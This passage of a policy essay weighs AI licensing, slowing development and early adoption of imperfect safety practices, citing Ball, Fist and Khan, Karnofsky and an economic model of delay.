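A regulator could also do harm. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body. He warns that licensing would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He still thinks a completely hands-off approach is unlikely to work, and wants private organisations to do much of the checking. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They would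 prepare for a slowdown by defining when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and would avoid rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

Rules written too early may rest on poor evidence, but waiting for mature ones could take decades. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies adopt imperfect safety practices early and revise them often. Doing so doesn't require releasing models early.

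Slowing deployment also delays what developers learn from use. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model because employees were using it. This is a good reason for limited releases when people can detect and reverse the failures, but nobody can safely learn about catastrophes this way.

The value of a delay depends on how much risk it removes and what people lose by waiting. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety research continues while capability research slows. If the companies learned nothing from the safety research, even a common rule would not slow them down. If the research did reduce the risk, the public might still prefer a different pace from the one that is best for the companies jointly. It might prefer a faster pace because it goes without the benefits of AI while it waits, or a slower one because a catastrophe would do far more harm than wiping out the companies'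 profits.
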